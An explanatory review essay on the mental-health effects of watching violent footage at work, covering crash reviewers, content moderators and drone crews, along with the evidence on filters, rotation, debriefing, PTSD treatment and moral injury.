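Laboratory experiments are better at establishing cause, because researchers choose what people watch and can measure them beforehand. In *Investigation of the impact of total sleep deprivation at home*, participants watched 11 distressing clips in 15 minutes, including scenes of a car crash and the aftermath of genocide. They were told to imagine being there and not to look away. Researchers then counted intrusive memories, which are scenes from the clips that participants remembered without trying to.

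These experiments show that healthy people can have intrusive memories of something they saw only on film, but not that film causes lasting illness. *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory* cautions that the method is not meant to simulate repeated and prolonged exposure, or the most extreme real footage. Participants are also told to imagine being at the scene, which is nearly the opposite of an investigator's task of measuring what happened.

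### How often, or how long?

A reviewer could watch violent footage for an hour every weekday or for five hours every Friday. The weekly total is the same, but the daily reviewer gets less time to recover between sessions. Researchers need to record frequency and hours separately to find out which matters more.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a 2025 survey, reports that about 29 percent of moderators saw content every day that they found distressing. These moderators had more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw such content less often, but their general well-being was no different.

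Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 8.7 points higher on the secondary trauma scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 8.9 points higher than those who saw it more rarely, so the two less exposed groups differed by only 0.2 points. The survey calls this a dose-response effect, which normally means that symptoms rise with each increase in exposure, but the pattern, if it is real, looks more like a jump at daily exposure. The survey can't show whether weekly exposure is worse than monthly, because it put those moderators in one group.

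The link between exposure and symptoms could also be partly circular. Moderators reported how often they saw content that *they* found distressing. Someone who already has symptoms may find more of the same videos distressing than a colleague would, and so report more frequent exposure.

Anthony Feinstein and colleagues surveyed 116 journalists who handled footage from the public at three international news organizations. Their 2014 study is one of the few to compare how often people view violent images with how long they spend on them. Journalists who saw violent images more often had more symptoms of PTSD and depression, while the number of hours they spent on the images in a shift predicted only intrusive memories. The journalists were not randomly assigned to schedules, so those who saw violent footage daily may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

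*Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* studied members of the Israeli public who were only indirectly exposed to the attacks of 7 October 2023. Those who spent more hours watching news in the first week had a higher risk of PTSD, as did those who saw more gory videos. Frightened people may watch more news, though, so the viewing may not have caused the PTSD. They were also watching an attack on their own country while it was still a threat, whereas a crash reviewer in another city has less reason to feel in danger.

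For a crash reviewer, "frequency" of exposure could mean the number of deaths, viewings or hours of footage. An investigator who replays one fatal collision 40 times has watched one death 40 times, over perhaps an hour. An employer would need to log all three measures to learn which is associated with symptoms, because a count of cases would miss the replays and hours of footage would include a lot of empty road.

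### Sensitization or numbing?

Reviewers may become more sensitive to violence with each clip they watch. Woodhams and Duran's model makes this plausible, because a new clip can revive memories of earlier ones. Reviewers may instead feel less with each clip. This could be a harmless adjustment, much as a surgeon gets used to blood, or emotional numbing that spreads to the rest of life. CREST warns that frequent exposure to death and pain can reduce positive emotions and change how people see the world.

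Sensitization and numbing can occur in the same person. The DSM-5 lists an exaggerated startle response as a symptom of PTSD, along with detachment from other people and an inability to feel happiness or love. A reviewer might watch a fatal crash calmly at work and then panic when a bus brakes hard outside.

Existing surveys can't show whether sensitization or numbing is more common. Sensitization could explain the daily moderators' higher scores, but so could each clip doing the same small amount of harm and the harm adding up. Numbing could explain why the imagery analysts had low PTSD scores and high cynicism, but the cynicism could also come from night shifts. Analysts on those shifts had about three times the odds of high cynicism compared with analysts on day shifts.

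Resignations can also create a false impression of numbing. Suppose 100 people start reviewing crashes and the 20 whose distress is growing leave within a year. A survey of the other 80 would show little distress even if nobody had become numb.

A better study would test reviewers before their first violent clip and follow them until after they quit. Every few months, the reviewers would watch the same kind of crash clip while researchers measured their heart rate and asked how they felt. They would also answer questions about pleasure, closeness and fear outside work.

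| What is happening | Reaction to test clips | Feelings outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitization | Grows | More fear and jumpiness |
| Harmless adjustment | Shrinks | Little change |
| Emotional numbing | Shrinks | Less pleasure and closeness |
| Steady accumulation of harm | Stays about the same | Gradually worse |

Each test would need new clips that are as disturbing as the earlier ones, since people react less to scenes they remember. Assigning cases at random would also help, because managers might otherwise give the worst crashes to the people who seem to cope best, which would make heavy exposure look safer than it is.

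### Does numbing make reviewers less accurate?

A calm reviewer may do better work. They can take their time measuring the distance between a car and a pedestrian, while a distressed reviewer may look away or close the file early. In the Cruise crash, a reviewer who stopped the video at the first impact would have missed the 20 feet of dragging that followed.

Numbing could still distort a reviewer's judgments of severity. Suppose a reviewer rates a collision 4 out of 5 for likely injury in January and an equivalent one 3 in December. The reviewer may have noticed every detail in both videos but become harder to shock. If the company investigates only collisions rated 4 or higher, it will not investigate the second.

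Surveys that ask reviewers how well they are doing won't detect this kind of drift. Prince and colleagues found that about 6 percent of analysts felt ineffective at work, roughly the same share as in the comparison groups, even though the analysts were more exhausted. But the analysts were rating their own sense of accomplishment, and nobody checked their answers against the footage.

Laboratory simulations could test more directly whether people who see more violent images begin to miss injuries or only rate them as less serious. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, participants sort images as a moderator would and later record their intrusive memories. Researchers could adapt this method by scoring each decision as participants see more violent images.

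A company could test whether its reviewers have become numb by mixing old cases in with new ones. It would need to take the correct answers from hospital or accident records rather than from senior colleagues, who may also have become numb after years of watching similar footage.

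## What protects the people who watch?

The most direct protection is to send people fewer violent clips. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) expected software to reduce the work of content moderators but not to replace them, because mistakes are costly and the rules are subtle. Software has improved greatly since then, but crash footage is harder to screen because the software may mislabel the crash. If Cruise had relied on its software's mistaken "side impact" label to decide whether the San Francisco recording needed a human reviewer, perhaps nobody would have watched the dragging.

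### Softening the picture

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) describes two simple changes that Google tested on moderators doing their normal work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale or blurred ones for two weeks. Greyscale improved their positive mood, while blurring irritated them and lowered it. Neither change affected their negative feelings. The moderators knew that the images had been altered, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting one.

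Das and colleagues tested blurring with online workers, who each sorted nine images as sexual, graphic or safe. A strong blur that they couldn't remove cut accuracy by 27 percentage points. Workers who could reveal a small area by holding the mouse over it were as accurate as those who saw unblurred images. Of this group, 18 percent said such a job would leave them emotionally drained, against 40 percent of those who saw unblurred images. But they were imagining a job after doing about 14 minutes of it. Among workers who had to click to reveal each area, the figure was 51 percent, so a protective tool can also add to the strain.

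Later experiments did not find that blurring or greyscale protected viewers. In one, researchers randomly assigned 309 online workers to sort disturbing images that were unaltered, greyscale or blurred. All three groups had similar changes in mood and anxiety, and similar numbers of intrusive memories. They were also about equally good at spotting clear violations, because the researchers had kept the blur light enough for the images to stay recognizable. People who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain why the blur didn't help.

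In a second experiment, 365 people could choose the image format, and only 30 percent chose blur or greyscale. Those who did fared no better than the rest, yet about two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it had softened the images. An employer who only asks staff whether a filter helps could get a misleading answer.

Both experiments fixed the format for the whole task, so their results don't rule out a blur that workers can lift one area at a time. That design is still the most promising, but it needs a months-long trial that measures symptoms.

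Other filters involve similar compromises. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) found that turning photographs into drawings reduced 107 viewers' negative feelings by about 30 percent, and blurring part of the image by about 26 percent. Nearly all the viewers could still interpret the partly blurred image, but they relied mainly on the areas left clear. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) found that greyscale made social media images less arousing but not necessarily more pleasant, since viewers also rated the greyscale images furthest from neutral.

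Facebook also lets moderators mute the sound, and guidance for journalists recommends shrinking the window. Both are easy and sensible for recordings, but none of these experiments tested them. Journalists are also advised to imagine a thick pane of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. In *No Evidence of Protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) had 202 online workers sort disturbing images and told half of them to do this. It made no difference to their mood, anxiety or intrusive memories.

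### Why a live feed has to stay clear

A person who can still intervene may need the detail that a filter removes. Greyscale makes it harder to tell a red light from a green one, and muting the sound could make the person miss a siren. Greyscale would also have hidden the colour of the bright clothing that made the helicopter crews in Uruzgan stop firing.

Blurring only the distressing parts doesn't solve this, because software has to find those parts first. A filter that relied on the Cruise car's software would have missed the trapped woman's legs, while a more sensitive one might have hidden them from the worker who needed to see them.

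A better rule would be to keep the feed clear until the worker has done everything they can. Once an ambulance is on its way and the car can't move, the workstation could shrink or blur the picture, and a colleague could take over. The worker would need a way to restore the full view immediately if something changed. This proposal has not been tested.

Reviewers have more freedom. They can make a first pass with the sound off and reveal only the area they need to examine. An engineer who wants to know when the car braked may be able to find out from the car's data without watching the video.

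### Changing the work

Most advice on working conditions relies on surveys or common sense, not trials.

| Measure | Reason to expect a benefit | Evidence that it protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exposure | Moderators who see distressing content daily report more symptoms | Surveys only |
| Rotation to other work | Nobody sees violent footage every day | Recommended only |
| Breaks | Workers get time to recover | Pleasant pictures during breaks did little in one experiment |
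| Shorter, predictable shifts | Long hours and night work go with exhaustion and symptoms | Surveys only |
| Time between shift and home | Drone crews describe an abrupt switch to family life | Recommended only |
| Right to decline a clip | A worker can avoid footage that resembles their own trauma | Recommended only |

How much rotation helps depends on how harm grows with exposure, which is still an unanswered question. Suppose a company has one violent clip to review every working day, or about 250 a year. One reviewer would see all of them, while five taking turns would see about 50 each, or one a week. If daily exposure is especially harmful, as the survey of moderators tentatively suggests, sharing the work would reduce the total harm. If every clip does the same small amount of harm, sharing would only divide it among more people, though it could still keep any one person from reaching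 a breaking point.

*The War You Never Leave* (2025), an opinion article, calls for mandatory rotation of drone crews, some of whom have logged thousands of hours in combat roles. *Psychological Effects on UAV Operators and Proposed Mitigation Strategies to Combat PTSD* (Campbell, 2021), a master's thesis, proposes restructuring their workload. Neither tests its proposal. Limits on daily exposure are also hard to evaluate where they already exist. Zevo Health, a company that sells wellbeing services, discusses a study of content moderators in which the amount of distressing content they saw each day was not the clearest predictor of harm. The moderators' employers may already have capped their hours, which would leave little difference in exposure to measure.

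A proper trial would randomly assign teams to different limits and follow them for a year or more. It could use clinical interviews rather than questionnaires alone, as *I've Seen Enough* (2025) did when it compared moderators with technology support workers.

Breaks help people stay attentive, but there is less evidence that they prevent distress. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook and Cai (2022) had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented text posts and showed some of them pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures did little to help, and those who had been moderators longer felt worse. The experiment tested what to show moderators during breaks, so it doesn't show that breaks themselves are useless.

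Workers also need to be able to take the breaks they are promised. A moderator told the Oman Observer, in *Big Tech Moderators Unite to Fight Trauma*, that team leaders ask where people are and point to the growing queue. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), TikTok moderators at a contractor in Turkey had to use their "wellness breaks" to see the psychologist, which left less of that time for rest.

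Drone crews who fly missions from their home base get little time to unwind. Duque, in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*, contrasts them with troops on conventional deployments, who may benefit from a period to decompress before they go home. Drone crews would need something similar after a bad shift, perhaps half an hour of paid time, since unpaid time would lengthen an already long day.

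A large team could easily let reviewers decline a clip. This would work only if they could decline without giving a reason or hurting their performance scores. A live supervisor can't decline a crash that has already appeared on the screen, but could hand it over once somebody else is ready.

Predictable shifts have the strongest case of these measures, even without a trial. Tired people make more mistakes and sleep badly whatever they see at work, so better schedules would benefit an employer even if they prevented no PTSD.

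### Colleagues, leaders and psychologists

In surveys, support from colleagues looks more promising than formal services. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, moderators who sought support from colleagues had less distress and fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, while use of wellbeing services was not linked to less of either. The services may still have helped, since people in distress have more reason to use them. McDonough and colleagues describe a three-month resilience program for moderators, during which burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed about the same. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the program kept either from getting worse.

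Trauma Risk Management, which began in Britain's Royal Marines, trains people to support their colleagues after a traumatic event. They talk with those involved a few days after the event and again about a month later, look for signs of trouble, and direct anyone who needs it to professional help. Neil Greenberg and colleagues published a trial in 2010 in which 12 Royal Navy warships either adopted the program or carried on as usual. The program made no significant difference to sailors' mental health or to stigma. It may still get some people into treatment sooner, but employers shouldn't present it as a proven way to prevent mental health problems.

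In the Air Force's 2026 study of moral injury, support from leaders was associated mainly with a weaker sense of betrayal. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest training leaders to recognize moral injury and giving priority to people who have witnessed harm to noncombatants or feel responsible for it.

At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, psychologists and chaplains work alongside drone crews in a Human Performance Team. Units can request a presentation on the psychology of killing so crews know what reactions to expect. Crews can ask for help more easily when a psychologist is nearby, but they may not be allowed to discuss a mission with someone who lacks the right clearance. Staff at the base recommend giving support workers access to mission details when they join a unit.

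That doesn't remove a pilot's fear of being grounded. Conversations with military chaplains are confidential, but a chaplain can't treat PTSD. The armed forces could have one clinician treat a pilot and another decide whether the pilot may fly, and say in advance what the treating clinician must report to the other. Complete secrecy would be unsafe if, for example, a pilot were too ill to control an aircraft.

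Monitoring operators' mental state could make them more afraid to seek help. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews systems that estimate mental state from brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. These systems could detect overload early, but employers might later use the same data for promotion or discipline. Operators who fear this have a reason to hide distress from the systems as well as from doctors.

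### Debriefing after a bad event

In a typical psychological debriefing, a counselor meets people soon after a traumatic event, asks them to recount what happened and how they felt, and explains common reactions. Many participants like it, but in a 2002 Cochrane review of 15 trials, Suzanna Rose and colleagues found that a single session with an individual did not prevent PTSD.

One trial raised the possibility that debriefing causes harm. Thirteen months after patients were hospitalized with burns, 26 percent of those who had been debriefed had PTSD, compared with 9 percent of those who had not. The debriefed patients had more severe burns to begin with, so the session may not have caused the difference. A trial of group debriefing with 952 American peacekeepers found that it did not speed recovery compared with stress-management classes or no session.

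These participants had been through events in person, and nobody has run a comparable trial with crash reviewers. Still, the results are a good reason not to make staff describe their feelings in a compulsory session after every fatal crash. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against psychological debriefing for preventing PTSD. It suggests monitoring people who have milder symptoms in the first month and arranging a follow-up.

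Teams can still meet to establish what went wrong with a car or a strike, since that meeting has a different purpose. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest "specialized debriefings", and *The War You Never Leave* proposes routine counseling after missions. Both could avoid the problem if they were voluntary and led to further care for those who needed it.

### Treating PTSD and moral injury

The US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense published their current PTSD guideline in 2023. It recommends three kinds of individual therapy ahead of medication:

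- Prolonged exposure, in which patients repeatedly revisit the memory and gradually face situations they have been avoiding
- Cognitive processing therapy, in which they examine beliefs about the event, such as "it was my fault"
- Eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, in which they recall the event while following a moving object or another alternating signal

NICE likewise recommends trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy, usually over 8 to 12 sessions. Most of the supporting trials involved people who had experienced the trauma directly, but there is no obvious reason to offer less treatment to someone whose PTSD comes from footage they watched at work.

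Playing the video game Tetris may also help. In laboratory experiments, volunteers who watched a distressing film, received a reminder of it and then played the game had fewer intrusive memories but could recall the film just as well when asked. This would suit a crash reviewer who has to testify later, but the method is not yet a standard treatment for people who watch such footage for a living.

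Moral injury has no comparable standard treatment. *The War You Never Leave* argues that PTSD treatments don't fully fit drone crews because they focus on fear. This criticism applies more to prolonged exposure than to cognitive processing therapy, which Duque's colleagues suggest for operators' guilt. But therapy that treats guilt as a mistaken belief may not help someone who really did make a terrible decision.

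In another approach, adaptive disclosure, patients imagine conversations with a forgiving figure, and therapists encourage them to make amends. Brett Litz led a 2024 trial of 174 veterans with PTSD related to loss or moral injury, in which adaptive disclosure improved daily functioning more than a therapy focused on current problems. The approach is promising for drone crews, but the trial was not designed for them.

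### Would more autonomy spare people distress?

Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2024), in *A Taste of Armageddon*, accept that autonomous weapons could in principle relieve soldiers of the burden of killing and so reduce moral injury. They then ask whether this would give armed forces a duty to use the weapons. Their claim about moral injury is theoretical and is not based on a study of people who have used such weapons.

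Some experiments offer limited evidence that delegating decisions to machines protects people. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) found that people could escape blame more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person. The study measured blame, though, and people may still have nightmares about a decision even if nobody blames them for it.

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people felt less in control of events as automation increased. In one, a flight simulation, researchers asked people to estimate the time between an action and its result, because the interval seems shorter to people who feel they caused the result. A weaker feeling of control might reduce guilt, but it might also increase helplessness. These experiments didn't measure which effect is stronger.

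Longo argues that distance and autonomy don't reliably protect operators. A constant flow of data can make them feel in control until a sensor fails and they find they can't act. They may feel remorse even when nobody holds them responsible. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "agent regret" and gave the example of a driver who kills a child that runs into the road. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* connects agent regret to moral injury, which can come from a person's part in a death even if they did nothing wrong.

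Existing jobs provide some indirect evidence. Drone personnel who felt responsible for a bystander's death were more likely to have PTSD symptoms, so removing people from the decision might help. It would probably solve only part of the problem if they still had to watch, because intelligence analysts, who don't fire weapons, also had high rates of exhaustion and distress.

The worst arrangement for supervisors may be a veto they have little chance of using. If a weapon attacks unless its operator objects within a few seconds, the operator may see each wrongful death as one they failed to prevent. Someone with no veto might feel helpless but would have less reason for guilt. An experiment could compare guilt and intrusive memories in people who approved simulated attacks, people who had a veto over them and people who only watched.

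Records of what was on the screen would help supervisors as well as courts. If the records also include the last moment when a command could have worked, a supervisor can see after a death whether they had a chance to prevent it. This might not end their remorse, because Williams's driver felt remorse even though he knew the accident was unavoidable.
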